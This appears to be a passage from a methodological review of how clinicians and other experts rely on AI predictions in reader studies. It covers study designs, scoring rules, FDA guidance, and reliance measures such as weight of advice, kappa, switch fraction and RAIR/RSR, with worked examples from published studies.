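| Different patients in each condition | 159 | 60, once each | 60 |
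| Same patients in every condition, with a washout | 33 | 60, four times each | 240 |
| Same patients, first without AI and then with it | 35 | 50, twice each | 100 |

Radiologists viewed X-rays under four information conditions: the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with the AI's predictions, or with both. This design let the researchers compare the value of the history with the value of the AI's predictions, and check whether either one made the other more or less useful.

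Most of the radiologists took part in the design that used different patients for each condition. They read 15 patients' cases in one condition before moving to the next, with the conditions in random order, and never saw a patient twice. The researchers chose this over a purely parallel design because radiologists are expensive and differ in skill. It also made their estimates more precise. The standard error of the AI's effect on radiologists' errors was 0.004 with all the data, compared with 0.018 when they used only the first condition each radiologist met, which amounts to a parallel design. The smaller sample explains only part of this difference, because using about an eighth of the readings would by itself have increased the standard error less than threefold.

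The radiologists in the washout design had to return over several months, so they were recruited from the staff of a Vietnamese hospital group. They attended four sessions at least two weeks apart. In each session they read all 60 patients' cases, 15 in each condition. The conditions rotated between sessions, so that by the end every radiologist had read every case in all four conditions.

Two weeks is half of what the FDA recommends, but the researchers checked whether the radiologists had forgotten the AI's predictions. They compared second-session estimates for patients whose AI prediction the radiologist had seen in the first session with estimates for patients whose prediction the radiologist had not seen. If radiologists had remembered the predictions, their new estimates would have been closer to the AI's for the patients they had seen with AI before, but they were not. Seeing the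 prediction in the current session did move the estimates towards it.

This check can also detect whether radiologists remembered their own answers, though less reliably. A radiologist who repeated an earlier answer given with AI would also have stayed closer to the AI's prediction. But the AI moved estimates by only about 4 percentage points on average, so if radiologists remembered some of their answers, the effect on the data would have been very small.

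The remaining 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then the same 50 with it. The unaided readings always came first, so memory of the AI could not affect them. The researchers acknowledge that, with this fixed order, they cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of reading a case again. They used the other two designs to look for order effects and found none on diagnostic quality. Radiologists became faster with practice, however, so the researchers left the fixed-order design out of their analysis of reading time.

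### Veterinary radiologists who had to answer first

The direct way to test for anchoring is to require an initial judgement from some experts and not from others. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined the same 40 X-rays of dogs and judged whether each of 33 findings was present. A model gave a score for each finding and flagged those that scored 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the X-ray and the model's output together. The other eight had to complete their answers for each X-ray before they could reveal the output, and could then revise those answers.

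Radiologists who answered before seeing the prediction agreed with the model on 89% of findings, compared with 91% for the others. The gap looks small partly because most findings were absent and the model didn't flag them, which left little to disagree about. When the model did flag a finding, the radiologists who answered first marked it as present 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the others. Neither difference is strong evidence that answering first reduces agreement, because the study had few participants and used a lenient 10% threshold for significance (the one-sided p-values were 0.04 and 0.07).

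The radiologists who recorded a judgement before seeing the prediction rarely changed it. They revised 70 of 10,560 judgements, 65 of them towards the model. Seeing the predictions therefore added less than one percentage point to their 89% agreement with the model. Without the initial judgements, a reader might have mistaken that 89% for heavy reliance.

The revisions also give a rough estimate of how much the timing mattered. The model flagged 11% of findings, or about 1,160 of the 10,560 judgements, and the radiologists added 47 of the flagged findings after seeing the output. They had marked 65% of flagged findings by the end, so they must have marked about 61% before seeing any flags. If the group that saw the flags from the start would also have marked 61% without help, the flags raised its rate by about 10 percentage points, compared with 4 for the group that saw them later.

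Fogliato and colleagues also compared findings just below and just above the 60% threshold. The model scored these findings almost equally but flagged only those above the threshold. Among radiologists who saw the flags from the start, the chance of marking a finding as present jumped by 24 percentage points at the threshold, compared with 11 points among those who answered before seeing them. Because the second group revised its answers so little, most of its jump probably reflects real differences between the findings on either side of the threshold. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore a better estimate of the flag's influence than the full 24 points.

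The timing mattered mainly for flagged findings that were not critical to the animal's health. For these, the rate was 76% when experts saw the model's prediction from the start and 65% when they answered first. For critical findings, the rates were 67% and 65%. This suggests that experts are less easily swayed when a mistake would matter most, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the main results, so it needs repeating.

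Requiring an initial judgement barely changed the radiologists' overall accuracy, which was 90% with it and 91% without (the model alone scored 94%). The researchers also looked separately at findings on which they expected radiologists to agree, where the reference standard was most reliable. On these findings, radiologists who gave an initial judgement were right more often than the others when the model was wrong (66% against 62%), but less often when it was right (94% against 96%).

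They also called the model useful less often, for 17% of images compared with 36% in the other group, although both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished case takes effort, and these radiologists often spent little time on the model's output. That effort is probably greater with 33 findings per image than with a single question, so the very low rate of revision may not apply to simpler tasks.

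Fogliato and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier experiments with lay people. One found less reliance on wrong advice when people answered first, one found a marginal gain in performance, and one found no difference. A sequential study probably understates how much experts would rely on a prediction they saw from the start, by an amount that depends on the task. If experts at work will see the prediction immediately, researchers can measure the difference by adding a concurrent arm to the study.

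### What to record

A yes/no answer is easy to collect but hides most changes of opinion. Suppose the model gives a 90% probability of disease. After seeing it, one expert raises their own estimate from 10% to 45%, and another from 48% to 52%. If both say "yes" above 50%, only the second expert's answer changes, although the first moved almost nine times as far. Yes/no answers also hide increases in confidence when the model agrees with the expert. Someone who goes from 60% to 95% says "yes" both times, but may skip a further test because they are now far more certain.

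Agarwal and colleagues therefore had radiologists report the probability of each condition on a continuous slider. The slider was divided into six ranges, labelled with terms radiologists commonly use in reports, from "highly unlikely" (below 10%) to "highly likely" (90% or more). The labels help people who rarely think in percentages to use the scale in similar ways.

Fogliato and colleagues started their slider at 0%, and about three quarters of the answers stayed there. They could not tell whether the radiologists were certain that a finding was absent or had not moved the slider. A slider that starts empty and requires a click avoids this ambiguity.

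Researchers should also record what the expert would do, because the probability alone does not determine it. Agarwal and colleagues asked whether the radiologist would recommend treatment or follow-up for each condition. From the probabilities and recommendations, they estimated that the median radiologist with AI considered a false alarm half as bad as a missed condition. Someone with those priorities should act once the odds of disease exceed 1 to 2, a probability of one third. Researchers who assumed a cut-off of 50% would count a recommendation at 40% as an error of judgement, when it reflects caution about missing disease.

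When an expert answers a yes/no question with a probability, the probability already expresses their confidence. Researchers have to ask about confidence separately when the expert chooses among several options or estimates a number, such as next month's sales. They should ask before showing the prediction, because initial confidence strongly predicts whether people will change their answer.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied 27 master's students in science and engineering, who solved visual puzzles and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers analysed 206 trials in which a student's first answer differed from the AI's. Students adopted the AI's answer in 82% of the trials where their confidence was lowest and 36% of those where it was highest. Less confident students were still more likely to adopt the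 AI's answer after the researchers allowed for whether the student and the AI were right.

The participants were students working on puzzles, and experienced professionals may have better grounds for confidence. But if experts behave roughly like this, overall reliance will depend heavily on how hard the cases are. A hospital that tests a model on difficult scans could find twice as much switching as one that tests it on easy scans, even if radiologists at both hospitals think equally well of the model. Researchers can avoid a misleading comparison by reporting reliance separately for each level of initial confidence.

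Asking about confidence again at the end can reveal effects that accuracy does not. Cohen and colleagues recorded students' answers to puzzles before any help, after they saw the AI's answer, and after they saw an explanation of it. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation. No group looked at the puzzles three times without AI, so some of these changes may come from having more time to think.

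Time helps to show whether experts rejected a prediction immediately or went back to the scan and looked again. In a sequential study, researchers should separately record the time spent before and after the prediction appears. Agarwal and colleagues logged active time and clicks without explicitly telling participants, which avoids making them hurry but may need an ethics board's approval. Researchers also need a rule for breaks. Fogliato and colleagues excluded any image on which a radiologist spent more than 15 minutes, about 3% of the total.

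### Paying for honest probabilities

Experts may exaggerate their probabilities to appear decisive, or report 50% to avoid being wrong. A scoring rule is a formula for grading a reported probability against what turned out to be true. Under a proper scoring rule, experts expect the best score when they report what they believe.

The most common proper rule uses the squared error. If the condition is present, an expert who reports probability *r* has an error of (1 − *r*)². If it is absent, the error is *r*². An expert who believes the probability is 0.7 therefore expects an error of 0.7 × (1 − *r*)² + 0.3 × *r*². This is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if the expert reports 0.7, and 0.30 if the expert reports 1.

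| Report by an expert who believes 0.7 | Expected squared error | Expected plain error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The last column gives the plain distance between the report and the truth. Scoring experts by this distance rewards exaggeration, because the expert does best by reporting 1. Squaring the distance penalises large errors enough to remove the incentive to exaggerate.

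If the payment depends directly on the squared error, people who dislike risk may still shift their reports towards 50%, where the payment is the same whatever the truth is. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this with a binarized scoring rule, which fixes the prize and changes only the chance of winning it. They offered some radiologists a $120 bonus and paid it if a random number between 0 and 1 exceeded the radiologist's average squared error. An average squared error of 0.21 gives a 79% chance of the bonus, and 0.30 gives a 70% chance. Radiologists who want the bonus should therefore report honestly, whatever their attitude to risk. They were told in the instructions that their best estimates would maximise their expected payment, and could click to see the full mathematics.

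The rule discourages a habit of exaggeration much more than an occasional careless answer. Exaggerating once from 0.7 to 1 raises the expected average error over 60 answers by only 0.09 / 60 = 0.0015, which costs the expert 18 cents in expected bonus. Doing so on every answer costs $10.80.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the bonus had no significant overall effect on accuracy, on time or on how far radiologists moved towards the AI's predictions. But when radiologists had no clinical history, those offered the bonus moved 5.4 percentage points closer to the predictions, compared with 3.3 points for those not offered it. The difference is more than twice its standard error, though it is one of many comparisons and may be due to chance. Payment for accuracy could plausibly make people take advice more seriously, and a study that offers it might then overstate reliance in ordinary work.

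In a sequential study, researchers have to reward both judgements. If only the final one counts, experts have little reason to work hard on the initial one, which makes the prediction look more influential than it is. One solution is to pick one of the two judgements at random after the study and pay for that one.

### What the FDA asks of reader studies

The FDA's guidance is not binding, and it covers software that detects possible abnormalities, not software that diagnoses them or flags urgent scans. It is still a useful checklist for other studies that compare experts with and without a model.

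The FDA recommends matching the study design to how clinicians will use the product. A sequential design is suitable if they will see the software's marks only after reading the scan themselves. If the marks will be available throughout the reading, the FDA suggests a crossover design with separate sessions. Researchers should normally compare against the same kind of reading without the software, although they can also compare against two clinicians reading each scan if the software acts as a second reader. They should randomise readers, cases and reading conditions, and fix the analysis in advance. The FDA notes that having every reader read every case gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases.

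Readers should practise on cases that are not in the test. The FDA gives the example of asking them first for a clinical yes/no decision, such as whether to call the patient back, and then for a rating consistent with it, perhaps on a 100-point scale. The ratings show how well readers separate diseased from healthy patients across all cut-offs, while the yes/no decisions show how many diseased patients they catch and how many healthy ones they correctly clear. The FDA wants researchers to calculate these last two figures from the yes/no decisions rather than infer them from the ratings.

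The FDA allows researchers to include extra diseased patients or difficult scans, but advises against choosing cases according to how well the software performs on them. Studies of reliance often choose cases this way, by adding ones the model got wrong. The FDA wants to know whether readers perform better with the software, and the measures it suggests all concern accuracy, not reliance. But a sequential study for the FDA collects the before-and-after judgements needed to measure reliance, so its sponsor could, without recruiting anyone else, report how often readers followed the software's wrong marks.

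## Measuring how far experts move towards the prediction

Researchers can measure how much closer an expert moved to the prediction by comparing it with the expert's initial and final judgements on the same case. The usual measures do not use the reference standard, so researchers can calculate them without knowing the right answers. Some measures also leave out the initial judgement, and those are the easiest to misread.

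### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which the expert's final judgement matches the prediction. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, and 8 of them reported this measure, probably in part because it needs only one judgement per case. But the expert in the invented example of 100 cases agreed with the model in 71 of them before seeing any predictions, so 71% agreement after seeing them would be no sign of trust.

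Cohen's kappa is a common attempt to correct for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the expert and the model would match if their answers were unrelated but each kept its current rate of "yes" answers. Suppose half of the 100 cases are positive, and the expert and the model each make errors equally often on positive and negative cases. Each then gives 50 "yes" answers, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. With observed agreement of 0.71, kappa is (0.71 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.42, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

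This expert has a kappa of 0.42 with the model without having seen any of its predictions. Their answers are related because they are looking at the same scans and are both usually right about them. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for this relationship, so a value of 0.42 is not in itself a sign of influence.

Kappa also depends on how common the condition is. If only 10 of the 100 cases are positive and the error rates stay the same, the expert says "yes" in 26 cases and the model in 22. They still agree in 71 cases, but chance agreement rises to 0.26 × 0.22 + 0.74 × 0.78 = 0.63, and kappa falls to 0.21. Two hospitals with the same model and equally skilled experts could therefore report very different kappas if the condition is more common among one hospital's patients.

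### Two studies with the same final agreement

The change in agreement is more informative than its final level. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) measures influence as the rise in chance-corrected agreement with the AI from the initial to the final judgement. It calculates this for four studies of clinicians who answered each case before seeing an AI's advice. In one, 12 radiologists looked for lesions in 120 knee MRI scans, and in another, 7 orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 12 X-rays.

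| | Knee MRI | Spine X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the AI | 71% | 72% |
| Answers changed after the advice | 6% | 24% |
| Answers changed to match the AI | 3% | 19% |
| Rise in chance-corrected agreement | 0.00 | 0.27 |

The two groups' final agreement with the AI was almost identical, but the radiologists had agreed with it just as often before they saw its advice. They changed few answers, and about half of those changes were away from the AI's answer, so the changes cancelled out. Among the orthopaedists, 19% of answers changed to match the AI's and about 5% changed to differ from it, so agreement rose from roughly 58% to 72%. The X-ray study had only 84 pairs of judgements, so its 0.27 is a rough estimate. Even so, anyone who saw only the final agreement would have concluded that the two groups relied on the AI equally.

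### Switch fraction

The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the expert switches to the model's answer. In the running example, an expert who switches in 13 of the 29 disagreements has a switch fraction of 45%. Unlike agreement, the switch fraction excludes cases where the expert's initial answer already matched the model's.

Campagner and colleagues give two formulas under this name. The first divides by the initial disagreements and the second by all the recommendations. The second would give the same expert 13%. By the first, the knee radiologists switched in about 10% of their disagreements with the AI and the orthopaedists in about 45%. A reader comparing two papers needs to check which denominator each one used.

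Dividing by the disagreements alone makes the estimate less precise, because there are fewer disagreements than cases. With 29 disagreements, the margin of error around 45% is about plus or minus 18 percentage points, even if the cases are independent. The switch fraction also omits experts who first agreed with the model and then moved away from it, as happened in about 3% of the knee readings. And it includes switches that experts would have made on a second look at the case without seeing a prediction.

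### Distance from the prediction

When experts estimate a number, they rarely match the prediction exactly, so researchers measure how close they come. The simplest measure is the average distance between the final judgement and the prediction. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) tracked this distance over time in an experiment where participants chose production quantities with advice from an algorithm. The distance did not narrow meaningfully under two of the three kinds of advice. Tracking the distance over repeated decisions gives some evidence of influence even when nobody has recorded an initial judgement.

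The distance between an expert's final answer and the model's prediction does not show how far the expert moved, a weakness it shares with percentage agreement. Suppose the model predicts sales of 60 and two forecasters both settle on 58. Both end up 2 units away, but one started at 40 and moved almost all the way to the prediction, while the other started at 58 and did not move. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) added an experiment because distance alone might have hidden differences in how much people had updated their predictions. The experiment used both distance and weight of advice to compare people's responses to models of varying transparency and to a human expert.

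### Weight of advice

Weight of advice, which the psychologists Harvey and Fischer introduced in 1997, is the share of the distance from initial judgement to prediction that the final judgement covers:

weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) / (prediction − initial judgement)

A forecaster who starts at 40, sees a prediction of 60 and settles on 45 has moved 5 units out of a possible 20, so the weight on the prediction is 5 / 20 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the forecaster did not move, and 1 means they adopted the prediction. Some papers instead report the weight on the expert's own estimate, which is 0.75 here.

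Published formulas need checking before use. Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down in an appendix, which would turn 0.25 into 4 and give no value for an expert who did not move.

The measure is designed for numbers. If researchers code "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, an expert who first disagrees with the model gets a weight of 1 for switching and 0 for staying, so the average weight over those cases is the fraction in which the expert switched. If the expert agreed with the model from the start, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined.

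When experts give probabilities, the measured weight they put on the prediction depends on the scale. Suppose a radiologist first gives a 50% chance of disease, sees a prediction of 99% and settles on 90%. In percentage points, the radiologist has moved 40 of the 49 points towards the prediction, a weight of 0.82. But the radiologist's final estimate leaves a 10% chance that the patient is healthy, ten times the 1% implied by the prediction, and this difference is only 9 percentage points. The log-odds scale treats equal ratios of odds as equal distances. The radiologist's odds of disease rose from 1 to 9, and the prediction's odds are 99, so the weight on this scale is ln 9 / ln 99 = 0.48. Either scale can be reasonable, but researchers should choose one before they see the data.

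### How the ratio breaks

Weight of advice becomes unstable when the initial judgement is close to the prediction. For example, if a forecaster starts at 58, sees a prediction of 60 and settles on 55, the change is −3 and the gap is 2, so the weight is −1.5. Many papers, including the one by Campagner and colleagues, print the formula with absolute values, which remove the sign that shows the direction of movement. The weight then becomes 1.5, which looks like extreme reliance even though the forecaster moved away from the prediction.

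A single forecast revised away from the prediction can distort the average. Suppose a study contains ten forecasts, each revised after a prediction of 60. In nine, the forecaster goes from 40 to 45, and in the tenth, from 58 to 55. The average then depends on how the researchers treat the tenth.

| Treatment of the ten forecasts | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the signed ratios | 0.075 |
| Average of the absolute ratios | 0.375 |
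| Signed ratios, limited to between −1 and 1 | 0.125 |
| Signed ratios, limited to between 0 and 1 | 0.225 |
| Absolute ratios, limited to between 0 and 1 | 0.325 |
| Signed ratios, leaving out gaps below 5 | 0.250 |
| Pooled regression | 0.248 |

Leaving out cases where the expert and the model nearly agreed works well here, but the cut-off is arbitrary, and the result no longer describes those cases. Statisticians face the same choice whenever they average ratios. *Estimation and Inference for Moments of Ratios with Robustness against Large Trimming* (2017) explains that small denominators can give the average a large variance, and proposes a method designed to remain reliable despite the bias from trimming observations.

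Limiting the weights to a fixed range is also common. *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) asked people what monthly payment would reach a savings goal, then showed them the average of 20 answers from a GPT model. It set weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1, citing Logg's work as a precedent. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) describes a looser limit, from −1 to 1, which allows negative weights.

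A lower limit of 0 creates a bias towards finding reliance. If an expert ignores the model but their second answers vary randomly, with half moving 0.3 of the way towards the prediction and half moving the same distance away from it, the signed average is correctly 0. Replacing the negative values with 0 raises the average to 0.15. Combining this limit with absolute values is worse, because the forecaster who went from 58 to 55 then counts as having fully adopted the prediction.

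Pooled regression uses least squares to find the single weight that best relates the changes in experts' judgements to the gaps between their initial judgements and the predictions. This avoids dividing by the gap in each case. The result equals an average of the individual ratios in which each ratio counts in proportion to its squared gap. A case with a gap of 20 therefore counts a hundred times as much as a case with a gap of 2, so the unstable ratios produced by small gaps have almost no effect.

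### One forecasting experiment, two rankings

The choice between a ratio and a regression can change a study's conclusions. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) reports both for an online game that 69 people played as part of a university course. Players acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. After making an initial forecast, they saw a recommendation labelled as coming from the city's own "enterprise" AI, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The researchers had written all the recommendations in advance. For each source, players had two rounds in which they saw only its recommendation.

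| Source of the recommendation | Pooled regression weight | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Players relied on the enterprise AI most according to the regression but least according to the average ratio. Neither ranking is reliable, since the confidence intervals for the regression weights overlap heavily and none of the differences between the average ratios is statistically significant. The sources also appeared with different tasks in a fixed order, so even a clear difference might have come from the tasks.

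The difference in level is harder to dismiss. The estimated weight that players gave the enterprise AI was almost two thirds with one method and less than two fifths with the other. Unstable ratios do not explain this. Liu and Sinchaisri left out gaps below 5 units and limited the ratios to between 0 and 1, but the average for the enterprise AI stayed between 0.38 and 0.39 when they tried other cut-offs and removed the limits.

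The likely reason is that players covered a larger share of the gap when it was large. Suppose a player covers 2 units of a gap of 10 in one round and 80 units of a gap of 100 in another. The average ratio is 0.5, but the regression weight is 0.79 because regression gives more weight to the round with the larger gap. A few players whose initial guesses were far from the recommendation, and who then adopted it, could have had the same effect on the pooled result.

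The pattern may be reversed in other tasks. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes earlier work in which people seemed to ignore the advice furthest from their own estimate, though that work did not test the effect of distance directly. If experts discount predictions far from their own estimates, regression will give a lower figure than the average ratio. Researchers can check for this by plotting the weight against the gap, and should report both figures if they differ.

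The two methods also measure slightly different things. The average ratio weights small and large disagreements equally, so it describes a typical case. Regression measures how much of the total disagreement the experts gave up, which may matter more to a company whose losses come mainly from large errors.

Pooling everyone's forecasts gives only one weight for all the experts. *Mixed-effects regression* (Rebholz, Biella and Hütter, 2024) uses a model that estimates an average weight and each person's deviation from it. Its reanalysis of earlier experiments again found that people give more weight to advice labelled as algorithmic. Regression can also handle several predictions at once, for which the ratio has no obvious denominator. When Liu and Sinchaisri showed players both AI recommendations together, the fitted weights were 0.37 for the enterprise AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35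 for the player's own initial forecast.

### What an average of 0.5 can hide

An average weight of 0.5 could mean that every expert moves halfway to the prediction, or that half of them adopt it and the other half ignore it. Suppose several radiologists each put a patient's risk at 10% and the model puts it at 90%. In the first case, they all end at 50% and would probably order another test. In the second, half end at 90% and half stay at 10%, so the patient's treatment depends on which radiologist is on duty.

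If every expert moves halfway towards the prediction, a histogram of the individual weights has one peak at 0.5. If each expert either adopts the prediction or keeps their first judgement, the histogram has peaks at 0 and 1. Researchers can also plot each change of judgement against the gap between the first judgement and the prediction. When everyone moves halfway, the points lie along a single line with a slope of 0.5. When people either switch or stay, the points lie along two lines, one flat and one with a slope of 1.

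A histogram with two peaks can mean that some experts always switch and others never do, or that each expert switches in some cases and not in others. Plotting each expert's points in a separate row shows which is happening. This matters because training a few experts who habitually follow the prediction is different from helping all of them choose better when to follow it.

*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* separates the average into the share of participants who changed their response at all, which it calls the activation rate, and the weights among those who did, which it plots as a distribution. In the example above, the first group would have an activation rate of 100% and a weight of 0.5, and the second an activation rate of 50% and a weight of 1.

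### When the prediction is a text

When a model drafts a report or a plan, the expert can copy, edit or discard the draft. Researchers often measure how far the expert moved by calculating how similar the expert's text is to the model's, since they can't simply subtract one text from the other. One such measure, cosine similarity, represents each text as a list of numbers, such as how often each word occurs, and treats each list as an arrow. It is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. With word counts, it ranges from 0 for texts that share no words to 1 for texts that use the same words in the same proportions.

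*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) used this measure with 300 US adults recruited online, who were not professional planners. Participants wrote plans for four events, such as a camping trip or an office open day. A random half saw a list of steps from GPT-4 while planning the second and third events, and could use as much of it as they liked. Of the plans written with this advice, 25% were more than 80% similar to it, compared with 1% of plans written for the same events without advice.

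The 1% is a baseline, like an initial judgement in other studies, because it shows how often people would have written something so similar without the advice. Because people were randomly assigned to see the advice or not, the difference of 24 percentage points is good evidence that it influenced them. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 200 participants could choose whether to request advice, and the figures were 53% with advice and 5% without. That larger difference is harder to interpret, since people who request advice may be more willing to copy it.

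Similarity is a poor guide to whether two texts mean the same thing. The sentences "scan shows a fracture" and "scan shows no fracture" share three of their four words, so their cosine similarity by word counts is 0.75. In a full-length radiology report, changing that one word would leave the similarity close to 1 even though the expert had rejected the model's main finding. "Lungs clear" and "no pulmonary abnormality" have similar meanings but share no words, so they score 0. Methods that also represent meaning reduce these problems but do not remove them. Different methods can give the same pair of texts different scores, so a threshold of 80% in one study may not correspond to 80% in another.

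Similarity also doesn't show which parts of the model's text people used, or what they left out because the text did. Colombatto and colleagues secretly deleted three important steps from each list of advice. Participants without advice included 25% of the deleted steps in their plans, compared with 18% for those who saw the shortened list. They found this only by having GPT-4 check each plan for these steps.

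For professional reports, researchers can similarly break the model's text into separate findings, record which ones the expert accepts, changes or rejects, and calculate a switch fraction for each kind of finding. If the expert writes a short draft before seeing the model's text, researchers can also tell which findings the expert already had.

### Influence and good judgement

Any of these measures can establish that a model influenced its users, given an initial judgement and a suitable comparison without the prediction, but not that the influence was warranted. In the knee MRI study, the radiologists' initial answers were 79% accurate and the simulated AI was 80% accurate. The radiologists barely moved towards the AI's answers, which could mean that they sensibly saw no reason to prefer its opinion to their own, or that they missed a chance to correct many of their errors.

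In the running example, the three experts who each switched in 13 cases have a switch fraction of 45%. If their switches are spread evenly between positive and negative cases, each expert's kappa rises from 0.42 to 0.68. Two of these experts became more accurate and the third became less accurate, but neither the switch fraction nor kappa measures this difference.

The same is true of numerical forecasts. The forecaster who went from 40 to 45 after seeing a prediction of 60 has a weight of advice of 0.25 whatever the actual sales are. The change reduces the error from 30 to 25 if sales turn out to be 70, but increases it from 10 to 15 if they turn out to be 30.

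## Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

To tell whether an expert was right to move towards a prediction, researchers need the reference standard as well as the expert's judgements before and after seeing it. They can then count how often the model helped the expert and how often it misled them.

### Eight patterns

The initial judgement, the prediction and the final judgement can each be right or wrong, so every reading falls into one of eight patterns. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reports how often each pattern occurred in seven studies of clinicians who judged each case before and after seeing an AI's advice. One is the knee MRI study from the previous section. In another, 21 endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions in 504 video clips with help from a real AI tool.

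| Expert at first | Model | Expert finally | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Shared error kept | 82 | 1,126 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Shared error corrected | 1 | 245 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right advice rejected | 238 | 251 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Right advice followed | 46 | 827 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong advice followed | 21 | 540 |
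| Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong advice rejected | 202 | 954 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Shared right answer abandoned | 11 | 173 |
| Right | Right | Right | Shared right answer kept | 947 | 6,464 |

Campagner and colleagues call every switch to the model's answer over-reliance, which can be confusing because an expert who corrects a mistake by following the model then shows "beneficial over-reliance". The counts for the knee scans add up to 1,548, although 12 radiologists reading 120 scans would give 1,440 readings. The percentages below are new calculations from the published counts.

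### Simple rates of overreliance and underreliance

The simplest rates are the share of wrong predictions that experts end up agreeing with and the share of right ones they end up rejecting. The knee radiologists agreed with 103 of the AI's 306 wrong answers (34%) and rejected 249 of its 1,242 right ones (20%). The endoscopists agreed with 1,666 of 2,865 wrong answers (58%) and rejected 424 of 7,715 right ones (5%).

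The endoscopists had made most of these mistakes before seeing the AI's advice. They had already given the same wrong answer as the AI in 1,371 of the 2,865 cases (48%), and the advice raised the figure by 10 percentage points, to 58%.

Physicians can make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its suggestion. In the randomised study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong AI diagnosis submitted the same one in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). In another group, where the software ran in the background, physicians never saw its wrong diagnosis but still submitted the same one in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so reporting the 57% alone as overreliance would claim far more than the data support.

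### RAIR and RSR

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures that avoid this problem by using the expert's initial judgement. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the expert was initially wrong and the model was right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the reverse.

RAIR = right advice followed / (right advice followed + right advice rejected)

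RSR = wrong advice rejected / (wrong advice rejected + wrong advice followed)

The knee radiologists had a RAIR of 16% (46/284) and an RSR of 91% (202/223). The endoscopists had a RAIR of 77% (827/1,078) and an RSR of 64% (954/1,494). An expert who always chose correctly between the two answers would score 100% on both.

Both measures exclude cases where the expert and the model agreed from the start. Schemmer and colleagues give two reasons. If the expert keeps the shared answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the model or on their own judgement. If the expert switches to a different answer, it is doubtful whether this counts as reliance. For example, an expert who looks at a scan again and corrects an error the model also made has not followed the model.

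However, RAIR and RSR leave out 67% of the knee readings and 76% of the endoscopy readings, including 418 in which an endoscopist abandoned an answer that matched the AI's. They also miss overreliance in experts who would have caught a mistake on a second look but stop looking because the model's prediction matches their answer. Finding such cases requires a control arm in which experts look again without a prediction.

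RAIR and RSR need to be read together, because an expert can score high on one of them without using any judgement. Suppose an expert switches to the model's answer at random in 20% of disagreements. This expert will follow 20% of the right advice and reject 80% of the wrong advice, so RAIR is 20% and RSR is 80%. At any rate of random switching, the two add up to 100%, so only the amount above 100% is evidence that the expert can tell right advice from wrong.

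The knee radiologists switched to 16% of the right answers and 9% of the wrong ones, while the endoscopists switched to 77% and 36%. The share of right answers adopted plus the share of wrong answers rejected is therefore 107% for the radiologists and 141% for the endoscopists.

### How often experts follow and how well they choose

An expert who follows a model about as often as they should may still follow it in the wrong cases, and one who follows it too rarely may choose those cases well. In the hundred invented cases, three experts each followed the model in 13 of 29 disagreements. The first had a RAIR of 59% and an RSR of 75%, the second 47% and 58%, and the third 29% and 33%.

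In the knee study, radiologists switched to the AI's answer in 13% of disagreements, although the AI was right in 56%. Their final answers were right in 49% of disagreements. If they had switched equally often but at random, they would have been right in about 46%, so their choices about when to switch were hardly better than chance. If they had always switched, they would have been right in 56%.

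The endoscopists followed the AI in 53% of disagreements, more often than it was right (42%). They resolved 69% of disagreements correctly, compared with 58% if they had always kept their own answer and about 50% if they had switched equally often at random. They seem to have had good grounds for deciding when to switch, perhaps because the advice led them to look again at something visible in the clip.

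The contrast does not show that endoscopists are better judges of AI than radiologists. The AI in the knee study was simulated, and its mistakes may have offered fewer clues than a real system's would. The other five studies also vary widely.

| Study | Followed the AI | AI was right | Clinician ended right | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 13% | 56% | 49% | 16% | 91% |
| Heartbeat patterns (ECG) | 32% | 68% | 55% | 41% | 86% |
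| Spine X-ray | 44% | 48% | 86% | 81% | 90% |
| Bleeding, colonoscopy video | 30% | 68% | 52% | 37% | 85% |
| Inflammation, capsule endoscopy | 26% | 57% | 56% | 34% | 85% |
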